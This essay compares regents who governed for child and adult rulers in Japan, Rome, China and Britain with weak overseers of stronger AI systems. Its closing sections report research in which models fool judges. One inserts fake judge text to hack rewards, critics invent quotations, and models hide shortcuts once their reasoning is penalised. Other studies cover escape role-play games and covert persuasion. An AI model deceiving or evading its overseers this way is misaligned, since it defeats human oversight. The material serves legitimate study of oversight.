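In Japan, regents kept governing after emperors came of age. Seiwa became emperor in 858 at the age of eight, and his maternal grandfather, Fujiwara no Yoshifusa, governed for him. Yoshifusa formally became regent only in 866, when Seiwa was sixteen and had already had his coming-of-age ceremony. Yoshifusa's adopted son Mototsune was regent for the next child emperor, whom he deposed in 884. Mototsune replaced him with a prince in his fifties, who in gratitude let him see all state business first. Under the following emperor, Uda, this role became an office, the *kampaku*, or regent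 for an adult.

Uda was about twenty when he learned how much he depended on his regent. His edict appointing Mototsune used an old Chinese title for the position, and a scholar told Mototsune that the title was purely honorary. Mototsune stopped handling government business, and for months very little got done. Uda had to withdraw the edict and blame the man who had drafted it. Mototsune could stop the government without soldiers or custody of the emperor because the officials were used to working through him.

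The Fujiwara kept the arrangement going by marrying their daughters to emperors. The sons of these marriages usually grew up among their mothers' relatives, and when one came to the throne, his maternal grandfather or uncle became regent. Emperors often abdicated young, which made room for another child. Fujiwara no Michinaga, the most successful of the family, pressed the emperor Sanjō, who was losing his sight, to step down in 1016 in favour of Michinaga's seven-year-old grandson. Two more of Michinaga's grandsons later became emperor.

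Michinaga would have gained little by taking the throne himself. He already controlled appointments, and his sons could inherit his position. Only members of the imperial family, who traced their descent from the sun goddess, could be emperor. If a Fujiwara had broken that rule, other noble houses and rival branches of his own family could have broken it too.

This system depended on the regents having imperial grandsons. The daughters whom Michinaga's sons married to emperors left no surviving boys, and in 1068 Go-Sanjō became emperor at thirty-three. He was the first emperor in about 170 years whose mother was not a Fujiwara, and he set up an office to inspect the title deeds of private estates, including the regents' own. His son Shirakawa abdicated in 1086 and kept governing from retirement while children of his own line sat on the throne. The imperial family had recovered power by copying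 the Fujiwara, but the reigning emperor was still usually a child with a guardian.

### Generals in the late Roman West

In the late fourth century, the western Roman emperors depended on generals. Valentinian II became emperor in 375 at the age of four, and as an adult he tried to dismiss Arbogast, the general who controlled him. According to the Greek historian Zosimus, he handed Arbogast a letter of dismissal, and Arbogast tore it up and said Valentinian had not given him his command and could not take it away. Soon afterwards, in May 392, Valentinian was found hanged at the age of twenty-one.

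In *Child emperor rule in the late Roman west, AD 367-455*, Meaghan McEvoy studies how boys came to dominate the office of emperor and what happened when they grew up. Her main example is Honorius, whose reign in the West began in 395, when he was ten, and lasted twenty-eight years. According to a 2014 review of the book in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, she argues that Honorius never made the transition to adult rule. He attended to ceremony and religion, while the generals Stilicho and then Constantius ran the army. He did not intervene when court factions fought over who would hold power behind him.

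Stilicho became the emperor Honorius's father-in-law, and Constantius became his brother-in-law. In 408 Stilicho's enemies at court turned Honorius against him, and Stilicho was executed. His death did not give Honorius control of the army, because Honorius had never commanded it and nobody expected him to. Within a few years Constantius filled the vacant post of guardian.

Both men had good reasons to leave Honorius on the throne. An emperor of the ruling dynasty gave their orders legitimacy, and his relatives in Constantinople had an army. Constantius did become co-emperor in 421, but Constantinople refused to recognise him, and he died the same year. After Honorius died in 423, a civil official called John took the throne. In 425 an eastern army overthrew John and installed the six-year-old Valentinian III. The general Aetius, who had backed John, arrived too late to save him. Aetius made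 terms with the new government and later became its most powerful man, without trying to become emperor.

McEvoy gives Aetius a larger role in Valentinian III's reign than the emperor's mother, Galla Placidia, and rejects the common view that she dominated her son. The eastern court's support for Valentinian kept Aetius from marrying into the dynasty as his predecessors had. In the 440s Valentinian began to behave more like an adult ruler, with a more personal tone in his laws and long stays in Rome. In 454 he killed Aetius with his own hands, and six months later two of Aetius's former followers killed Valentinian.

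Edward III had also attacked his guardian in person, but he had friends ready to govern with him, and Mortimer had few followers left. Valentinian III had not yet built an alternative to Aetius, whose soldiers were still armed and angry. Valentinian's chief outside supporter, the eastern emperor Theodosius II, had died in 450.

McEvoy thinks these long reigns permanently separated the emperor from command of the army and made a passive emperor acceptable. The dissertation *Crisis of Legitimacy* (2013) puts more weight on events, and traces the later loss of imperial authority to the challenges Honorius's government faced between 405 and 425. The two explanations are compatible, because usurpers and invasions made a general indispensable, and an emperor who had never led an army could not replace him.

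### Cixi and two emperors

After the coup of 1861, the dowagers Cixi and Ci'an governed for the Tongzhi emperor and formally handed over power in February 1873, when he was sixteen. In September 1874 he dismissed Prince Gong and several other senior ministers who had objected to his plans to rebuild a palace. The dowagers restored them almost at once. The ministers may well have been right about the cost, but the emperor had tried to overrule his old guardians and failed. He died of an illness in January 1875, leaving no children.

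Cixi then helped choose Tongzhi's successor, her three-year-old nephew, who became the Guangxu emperor. By custom the throne should have gone to someone of the next generation, who could be adopted as Tongzhi's son. That would have made Tongzhi's widow the new emperor's mother, with a better claim than Cixi to govern for him. Guangxu was instead adopted as the son of Tongzhi's father, so Cixi was again the mother of a child emperor. After Ci'an died in 1881, Cixi had no equal at court.

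Cixi withdrew in March 1889, when Guangxu was seventeen, shortly after marrying him to her niece. She moved to the Summer Palace but still saw important papers, and officials sought her approval for the highest appointments. Guangxu had studied for years under Weng Tonghe, a leading Chinese scholar, and then handled routine government for nine years. He therefore had much more education and practice than Edward III or Kangxi.

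In June 1898 Guangxu began ordering many reforms to schools, examinations and the bureaucracy. Within days Weng had lost his post, and Cixi's ally Ronglu had command of the troops around Beijing. In September the reformers asked Yuan Shikai, a general with a modern army, to act against Ronglu and surround Cixi's palace. Yuan told Ronglu, though historians disagree about whether his report reached Cixi before she acted. On 21 September she took back control, under an edict in which Guangxu begged her to instruct him in government. She had six reformers executed and kept the emperor largely confined for the rest of his life.

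Guangxu had more formal authority than Kangxi had in 1669, but Cixi controlled the nearby troops. Guangxu also had no senior relative to help him as Xiaozhuang had helped Kangxi, because his senior relative was Cixi, the guardian he needed to escape.

Cixi kept Guangxu on the throne because her position depended on being the emperor's mother, and as a woman she could not expect officials to accept her as emperor. In January 1900 she prepared to replace him by naming a teenage prince as heir, but provincial officials and foreign diplomats objected to any deposition, and she dropped the prince in 1901. Guangxu died on 14 November 1908, the day before she did and just after she had arranged for two-year-old Puyi to succeed him. In 2008 Chinese investigators concluded from his remains that he had died of arsenic poisoning, but nobody has proved who gave it to him.

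### What ritual standing was worth

These emperors kept some religious or ceremonial roles. Honorius was the religious head of his court, Japanese emperors performed rites that no Fujiwara could, and Guangxu still sat beside Cixi at audiences. McEvoy treats rule by a ceremonial emperor as a workable form of government that people accepted, not merely as the result of a king failing to grow up. A ruler who did not want to command armies may have preferred it.

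Ritual standing did help rulers survive. Honorius died of illness after a long reign, in a period when usurpers were regularly beheaded, and Yōzei, whom Mototsune deposed, lived to about eighty. Ritual standing protected passive rulers better than active ones. Valentinian III reigned safely for about twenty years while Aetius held the real power, then died within months of killing him.

The two cases differ on the test of restraint. Japan's regents refused to take the throne, which preserved it as an office Go-Sanjō could use when a gap opened in their control, and he could still inspect some of what the Fujiwara had gained. The western Roman emperors had no army left to take back. In 476 the general Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy, the boy Romulus, and did not replace him. The emperor's regalia went to Constantinople, because Odoacer no longer needed an emperor in Italy for people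 to obey his orders.

None of these rulers passed the test of handover while his guardian lived, though Valentinian III, who held power for six months, is a partial exception. Ritual authority was no substitute for being able to refuse the guardian and be obeyed. In one respect it made refusal harder, because as long as the ceremonies continued, officials could serve the guardian and still believe they were loyal to the emperor.

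## How often child rulers lost their thrones

Stuart Armstrong answered Robin Hanson with a list of child rulers who had lost their thrones, and a reader objected that the list had an obvious selection bias. Advisers have also overthrown many adult rulers. If a wide gap in understanding between rulers and advisers makes advisers more dangerous, children should have lost their thrones more often than adults did. Equal rates would be some evidence that the gap does little extra harm.

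This is the right comparison, but the adviser's absolute ability may matter as well as the gap in ability between adviser and ruler. Absolute ability hardly varied in these cases, because dukes who governed for children were about as clever as dukes who served adults.

### What a fair count needs

A fair count has to include every child ruler in the kingdoms it covers and compare them with adult rulers from the same kingdoms and centuries. The century matters because murders of European rulers became less common over time. Kokkonen and Sundell cite Manuel Eisner's finding that the rate fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth.

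The count also has to allow for how long each king was under age. A king who succeeds as a baby may spend fifteen years under age, and one who succeeds at fourteen perhaps four, so the baby has more time to lose his throne as a child. Dividing depositions by years of rule corrects for this.

Opalo, in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, quotes the abstract of a later study by Kokkonen and Sundell of 28 states over 800 years. The study used monarchs' natural deaths, because politics has little effect on when they happen, and found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war. Primogeniture reduced the risk. The study compared rules of succession, not child and adult heirs. But every minority begins with a succession, so an adult heir would probably have faced some of the same trouble that child rulers faced in their first years.

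Finally, a count of lost thrones applies only the survival test, which even a puppet can pass.

### Twelve children in England and Scotland

Six children came to the English throne between 1216 and 1547, and six to the Scottish throne between 1437 and 1567. The table shows how many years each reigned before taking over the government. Historians would date some of these takeovers a few years earlier or later, especially that of Richard II, who announced in 1389, at twenty-two, that he was old enough to rule.

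| Ruler | Age at accession | Years before taking power | End of the reign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry III | 9 | 10 | Died king, 1272 |
| Edward III | 14 | 4 | Died king, 1377 |
| Richard II | 10 | 12 | Lost the throne as an adult, 1399 |
| Henry VI | 8 months | 15 | Lost the throne as an adult, 1461 and 1471 |
| Edward V | 12 | Never took power; reigned 11 weeks | Lost the throne as a minor, 1483 |
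| Edward VI | 9 | Never took power; reigned 6 years | Died of illness at 15, 1553 |
| James II | 6 | 13 | Died when one of his own guns burst, 1460 |
| James III | 8 or 9 | 9 | Died in battle against rebels, 1488 |
| James IV | 15 | 7 | Died in battle against the English, 1513 |
| James V | 1 | 15 | Died of illness, 1542 |
| Mary | 6 days | 19 | Lost the throne as an adult, 1567 |
| James VI | 1 | 16 | Died king, 1625 |

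Ten of the twelve child rulers took power. Edward V was the only one to lose his throne as a minor, and the only one to lose it to the man governing for him. Four more lost theirs as adults, if we include James III, who died in a civil war. Kokkonen and Sundell count such deaths as depositions.

The twelve spent a combined 126 years or so on the throne before taking power, with 0.8 depositions per 100 years. The ten who took power then ruled for a combined 235 years or so, with 1.7 depositions per 100 years. On these figures, rulers were deposed about half as often while other people governed for them.

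But the figures are far too small to show that children really were safer. At the adult rate, we would expect about two depositions in 126 years, and chance alone would produce one or none nearly 40 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate among minors runs from almost zero to about 4.4 per 100 years, more than twice the adult rate. If Richard III had failed in 1483, the count for minors would have been zero instead of one.

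Counting people instead of years makes the children look slightly worse. Three of the six children lost the throne, compared with three of the eight men who came to the English throne as adults in the same period: Edward II, Edward IV (for a few months) and Richard III, whom rebels killed at Bosworth. If age at accession made no difference, at least three of these six losses would still fall among the children by chance about 53 per cent of the time. The result also depends on counting Henry VIII, who succeeded at seventeen, as an adult. If he counts as a child, the rate is three in seven for both groups. The same comparison can't be made for Scotland, because every ruler who succeeded there between 1437 and 1567 was a minor.

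A larger study would have a better chance of detecting a difference. If minors lost their thrones at twice the adult rate of 1.7 per 100 years, a study would need roughly 700 years of rule by minors to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly seventy child rulers with minorities of average length. Ward counts nearly 100 child rulers in medieval Europe and Byzantium, so there are enough cases for such a study, but a difference much smaller than a doubling might still go undetected.

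### When the guardians fell instead

None of the six Scottish child rulers lost the throne before taking power, but rival lords seized or held four of them: James II, James III, James V and James VI.

The guardians did much worse than the children. James VI had four regents and stayed king throughout. An assassin shot the earl of Moray in 1570, raiders killed the earl of Lennox in 1571, the earl of Mar died in office in 1572, and the earl of Morton resigned in 1578 and was executed three years later.

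A child's crown may have been fairly safe because opponents could take the child's power without removing him. When an adult king governed badly, his opponents could blame his advisers for a time, but they eventually had to deal with him. Opponents of a minority government could get what they wanted by replacing the regent, and they needed the child to make the new government lawful. A low rate of deposition among children would therefore be weak evidence that their guardians were trustworthy.

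### The record of 961 monarchs

Kokkonen and Sundell's 2014 article covers 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They count a monarch as deposed if people within the state murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. The yearly rates below are their percentages divided by the average length of reign.

| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign in years | Depositions per 100 years | Average age at accession |
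|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son (primogeniture) | 451 | 16% | 21.6 | 0.7 | 26 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 | 4.0 | 30 |
| Eldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 | 6.3 | 35 |

States that used primogeniture may have been calmer for other reasons, so Kokkonen and Sundell also compared periods within the same state. The risk of deposition was about two-thirds lower when a state practised primogeniture than when it elected its monarchs. In England and Scotland, the twelve child rulers and the eight English adult rulers together had about 1.5 depositions per 100 years, twice the average under primogeniture.

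Primogeniture thus went with younger rulers and fewer depositions, so any extra danger from child kings did not cancel the advantage of a clear heir. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), by one of their later co-authors, makes this argument and quotes the historian Christopher Tyerman, who called minorities "paradoxical destabilizing tributes to greater dynastic stability". It also describes instability as the almost invariable result of a minority, which is compatible with a low rate of deposition because its main example, Henry III, kept his throne.

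Kokkonen and Sundell found that, among the 858 monarchs with full data, each extra year of age at accession raised the risk of deposition by about 2 per cent, but they did not test minors separately. At that rate, a king who succeeded at eight would face about a third less risk than one who succeeded at twenty-eight. They suggest this is because a young ruler could promise his supporters many years of rewards. The effect mostly disappears when they use another scholar's list of depositions, which leaves out nearly all murders and deaths in civil wars.

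Even if the age effect is real, it is a poor guide to the risks child rulers faced. The model fits one steady trend to rulers of all ages, most of them adults, so it could hide a special danger below fifteen. It also follows each monarch through the whole reign, including the adult years of those who succeeded as children. Fifteen years into their reigns, a king who succeeded at eight is twenty-three and one who succeeded at twenty-eight is forty-three, so part of the difference in risk may come from the older man's failing health.

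They also treat the child as the monarch and the regent as a servant, so they don't count the fall of a regent as a deposition. They count James V as a reigning king during the years when Angus held him prisoner, and they leave out all of James VI's regents.

Kokkonen and Sundell found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have lost the throne as monarchs succeeded by sons. This bears on Fortescue's warning against giving an heir custody of a child, because a child king has no son and his heir is often a brother or an uncle. But cause and effect may run the other way. A king who loses his throne at twenty has had little time to father a son, and whoever removes him can influence who comes next. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge that identifying heirs by who eventually took the throne creates this kind of problem.

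Brothers could also be useful. In *Blood is Thicker Than Water*, Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues studied relatives and depositions in 27 monarchies, and they argue that a monarch's family, including brothers, sons and daughters, was a key asset. Both findings could hold if a brother was a good supporter when a son stood ahead of him in the succession, but more dangerous when nobody did. The study examines monarchs' relatives, not their ages, so it does not settle whether a child ruler was safer with or without uncles.

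### Did the ruler's ability matter?

A child on the throne is an extreme case of an incapable ruler, and researchers have studied incapable rulers statistically. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) asked whether able monarchs improved the fortunes of their states. They started from the 1913 grades of Frederick Adams Woods, an MIT biology lecturer who rated the intellect of European rulers and the condition of their states as good, bad or in between. Both ratings exist for 339 reigns in 13 states.

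In these ratings, abler rulers tended to have more successful states, but historians may rate a king as clever because they know his reign went well. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore used inbreeding as a source of differences in ability that nobody had chosen for political reasons. Royal families married relatives for centuries without knowing that this could harm their children's minds, and hereditary succession put the heir on the throne whatever his ability.

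Geneticists measure inbreeding by the chance that both of a person's copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. This chance is 6.25 per cent for the child of first cousins and 25 per cent for the child of a brother and sister. For Charles II of Spain it was 25.36 per cent. His parents were uncle and niece, which alone would have given 12.5 per cent, and the rest came from marriages between relatives further back in the family tree. Ottinger and Voigtländer's results hold when they use only the inbreeding from earlier marriages, which makes it less likely that the results reflect a political reason for the parents' marriage.

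Ottinger and Voigtländer studied 238 reigns and found that more inbred monarchs were less able and that their states did worse. Using only the differences in ability that inbreeding predicts, they estimate that a ruler one standard deviation more able than another expanded the state's territory by about 16 per cent more over a reign, and its urban population by about 14 per cent more.

They then scored the limits on each monarch's power year by year, from 1 to 7, and called a ruler constrained if the average score shortly before the reign was above 4. An unconstrained ruler's ability made a large difference to territory and towns. For constrained rulers, the estimated effect was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In England, the ruler's ability mattered before 1600 but not afterwards, when parliament was much stronger.

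The evidence for this is weaker than the headline result makes it seem, because only about seventeen of the reigns (5 per cent) count as constrained. A separate measure, the share of years in which a parliament met, gives a similar result. It is available only by century, but it does not depend on the same few reigns.

These results concern how well the state did, and a state can do well even when its ruler cannot control his ministers. In 1659, the year Mazarin overruled Louis XIV's choice of wife, France gained Roussillon and most of Artois in a peace with Spain. The study would record these gains, but it does not measure whether Louis could overrule Mazarin.

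The finding about parliaments is ambiguous for the same reason. If a ruler's ability makes no difference to the state, parliament may have stopped foolish kings from doing harm while leaving sensible ones free to govern. Or other people may have been making the decisions, so the king's views no longer mattered. Subjects might be equally content with either arrangement, but a ruler who wanted to keep real authority would not be. A child king whose guardians ignore him is the clearest case of a ruler whose ability does not matter.

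### Regencies in the data

Ottinger and Voigtländer explain in *Supplement to History's Masters* that Woods listed regencies as separate reigns and, where he could identify the most important regent, graded that person's ability rather than the child king's. Alfonso V of Portugal, who became king at six in 1438, accounts for three reigns. His mother and his uncle Peter governed during the first, which lasted about a year. Peter governed alone during the second, until 1449, and Alfonso is listed as the ruler only in the third. Charles II of Spain accounts for two reigns, one for his mother's regency and one for his own rule.

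This suits a study of whether the person in charge was competent, but it leaves out the relationship between the child and the guardian. The data do not record whether Peter handed over power willingly or whether Alfonso could have dismissed him.

When the regent was not royal, Woods instead treated the monarch as absent or weak and gave the reign a minus for ability, however capable the regent was. Read literally, this rule makes Axel Oxenstierna's government of Sweden a period of weak monarchy, and any success it had counts as evidence that monarchs matter less.

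Regencies make up 65 of the 339 reigns, but the analysis of inbreeding excludes most of them because no single regent can be identified or the regent's family tree is unknown. Excluding the remaining 20 regencies reduces that sample from 238 reigns to 218 and barely changes the estimated effect of ability on the state's performance. The main result is therefore about adults who ruled for themselves. If strong parliaments were as rare during regencies as in the other reigns, about three of the 65 regents faced one, which is too few to show whether a parliament could limit the damage done by a bad regent.

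## Whether weaker overseers can check stronger AI advisers

AI researchers can repeat a test of oversight under different conditions, much as historians would if they could rerun a regency with a stronger parliament. They pair a weak overseer with a strong system thousands of times, on questions whose answers the researchers already know, and count how often the overseer answers correctly.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers judge the work of stronger AI systems. Developers need these methods partly for training, because they often train a model by rewarding answers that a judge, either a person or another model, approves. If the judge approves bad work that looks good, the model learns to produce more of such work.

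Most forms of scalable oversight use extra AI systems to help the judge. In a debate, two systems argue for opposing answers. A critic looks for faults in another system's work without having to produce its own answer. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks one stronger still. Researchers often compare these methods with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge, much like a child king with one guardian, has nobody else to ask.

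### Debate before human judges

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who could not find the truth alone might still recognise it once a capable opponent had pointed out the flaws in the false answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most people. In the basic version, judges chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of about 100 words. About half the judges started with a false belief about the subject, so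 the researchers could test both whether debate corrected people and whether it misled them.

Before the debate, 38 of 92 judges (41.3 per cent) chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 (57.6 per cent) did. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final result is not much better than tossing a coin. In another group, 58.4 per cent answered a related question correctly after their debate, which was not significantly better than chance.

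With a single adviser, the judges' accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, while their confidence rose. The adviser argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, so a judge would have been right about half the time either by always agreeing with it or by ignoring it and guessing. We cannot tell from the accuracy figures which the judges were doing. Either way, they did not correct the adviser often enough to become more accurate.

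Judges' confidence was more informative after they had read a debate. Of these judges, 61.3 per cent were right, compared with 75 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer could therefore choose to act only on confident verdicts, though little more than a quarter of the judges were that confident.

Combining several judges also helped. Carro and colleagues grouped judges retrospectively and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting judges confer after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

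### Debate before weaker AI judges

People cannot read a debate about every answer a model gives in training, so developers often use a cheaper model as the judge. Debate helped these judges much less reliably. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79 per cent, though chance might explain the drop, and Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The facts were probably already in these models' training data, so debate could do little to improve their answers and could still make them worse.

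Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker judge. They gave strong models 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, and asked a weaker model to judge whether each answer was correct. In one version, the strong model only defended its answer. In the other, it also played a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. The gains below are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

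| Task | Strong model | Judge | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
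| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

According to Elasky and colleagues, criticism helped a weaker judge when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. A wide gap in problem-solving ability was not enough. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more of the problems than its judge, but its criticism brought no benefit, while the larger Qwen model helped a judge that was only 8.5 points behind. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism instead of testing it.

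Where debate worked, the critic offered something the judge could check, such as an input that makes a program fail. Verbiest gave the Kangxi emperor the same kind of help by predicting the length of a shadow at noon. The debate judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, and rejected right answers about as often as before. One round of criticism produced nearly all of the improvement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. The experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it cannot show which condition matters more.

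### Learning to please the judge

The advisers in those experiments did not learn from one question to the next. During training, a model has many chances to find out what its judge will accept, and it may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge did not see the correct answers, which the researchers used to measure how often the model fooled it. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. One of its tricks was to insert text written as if by the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90 per cent of its answers by the time training was 30 per cent complete.

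They then trained the same model to also act as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and if six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded the model for matching the true answer. The gain from the critic is small, but with a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. That is more valuable, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

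The critic was no more honest than the solver. In early trials its critiques had no length limit, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long ones. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply helped with the weaker judge, although it had made no difference with the stronger one. Telling the critic to be an "honest broker" changed nothing, because it was still rewarded for winning.

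Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains it. They found that a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade. Their experiments were in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. A judge may find it much harder to resist a plausible argument about whether a policy is wise.

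### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a usually stronger Houdini, who tries to escape it. They played many AI models against each other and gave each model two ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, one for each role. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

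1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400)).

Equal ratings give an even chance. A Guard who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using a public ranking based on which model's answers people prefer. They theorized that skill in a role stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once there is nothing more to learn. The role with the steeper line gains more as models improve. In debate, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. When the task was to hide a fault in a computer program, greater ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard.

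They used the fitted lines to estimate how often overseers with the best number of intermediate steps would succeed in overseeing a system 400 points stronger in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AI systems have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
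| Backdoor code | Spot a program with a hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its company in a role-play | 9.4% |

The 51.7 per cent success rate in Debate is close to no oversight, because a judge who picks sides at random is right half the time. The rate is far higher than in the other games, but random play would almost never win those.

Intermediate steps help when the game favours the overseer. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able adviser, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The overseer then wins half the time against an adviser 400 points more able. If a system halfway between them in ability is added, the overseer has a 200-point advantage over it and wins 76 per cent of the time. Once that system is trusted, it oversees the strongest system with the same advantage. Both checks succeed in 0.76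 × 0.76 = 58 per cent of cases. With three steps the figure is 56 per cent, because each check is more likely to succeed but there is one more that can fail. If the game favours the adviser when the two are equally able, a single step seems to be best.

Engels and colleagues also considered repeated oversight. If each round fails one time in ten and a failure is permanent, the overseer has less than an even chance of still being in control after seven rounds.

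Their percentages are much less certain than the general decline. The models date from early 2025 or before and were playing roles the researchers assigned. An AI that can describe an escape may not be able to carry one out. The hidden faults only had to get past automated tests and an AI Guard, and many would have been obvious to a person. The calculation also treats each step as independent, although a mistake at one step could easily weaken the next.

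### Overseers that share a mistake

A rival adviser is useful only if it does not make the same mistakes, or tell the same lies, as the first. Wolitzky similarly warns about two advisers who can agree on a story beforehand. In the debate experiments by Carro, Elasky and Kenton and their colleagues, however, the two debaters were versions of a single model. Elasky and colleagues also cite 2023 research in which AI judges tended to favour their own answers.

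Carro and colleagues tested how shared errors affect panels of AI judges. They put three or seven judges on each panel, told some to hold a true belief about the subject and others a false one, and let them discuss a debate they had read. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, they tended to side with the majority, although, unlike the lesser men on Henry VI's council, they had no great lords to fear. On panels of three, 25.1 per cent of the judges in a minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2 per cent of those in a majority.

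Judges in the minority on panels of three were also more likely to give up a true belief than a false one. Of those who held the true belief, 25.8 per cent abandoned it, while 17.7 per cent of those who held the false belief switched to the true one. Requiring the panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent.

Panels that mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than panels of identical models. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy on the mixed panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, while accuracy on the others fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which could be chance. Seven judges did no better than three, which makes sense if the extra judges only repeat the majority's mistake.

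The mixed judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models. More importantly, the researchers planted the false beliefs themselves, so they could measure the damage a shared error does but not how often models from different companies share one.

### Whether an adviser can change the overseer's mind

AI systems have become very good at winning arguments with people. *This House Debates AI* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, won 51.2 per cent of 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. By June 2026 the best systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British firm at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading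 models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive.

People in experiments like these have usually agreed to discuss a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion when the subject had to come up naturally. They built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters from three American states used for twelve weeks. In the last eight, it argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

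The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert campaign shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points. The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject come up. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

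This is good news about ordinary users, but overseers are more exposed. Someone who asks an AI adviser whether a piece of work is safe has already raised the subject, so the adviser does not have to wait for a chance to discuss it. A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to this case. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to present a favourable view of social media to some of them. Those participants' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differed. The participants also knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which may have made them warier.

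In Crawford and Sobel's model, the ruler knows how his adviser is biased and allows for it. An overseer cannot do this if he doesn't know how the AI is biased.

### What advisers write in their reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer who reads it may find an explicit plan to take a shortcut. The overseer might then want to penalise the model for this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, estimates the effect of penalising a model's reasoning in this way, using a small training run that did not contribute to any released model.

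According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

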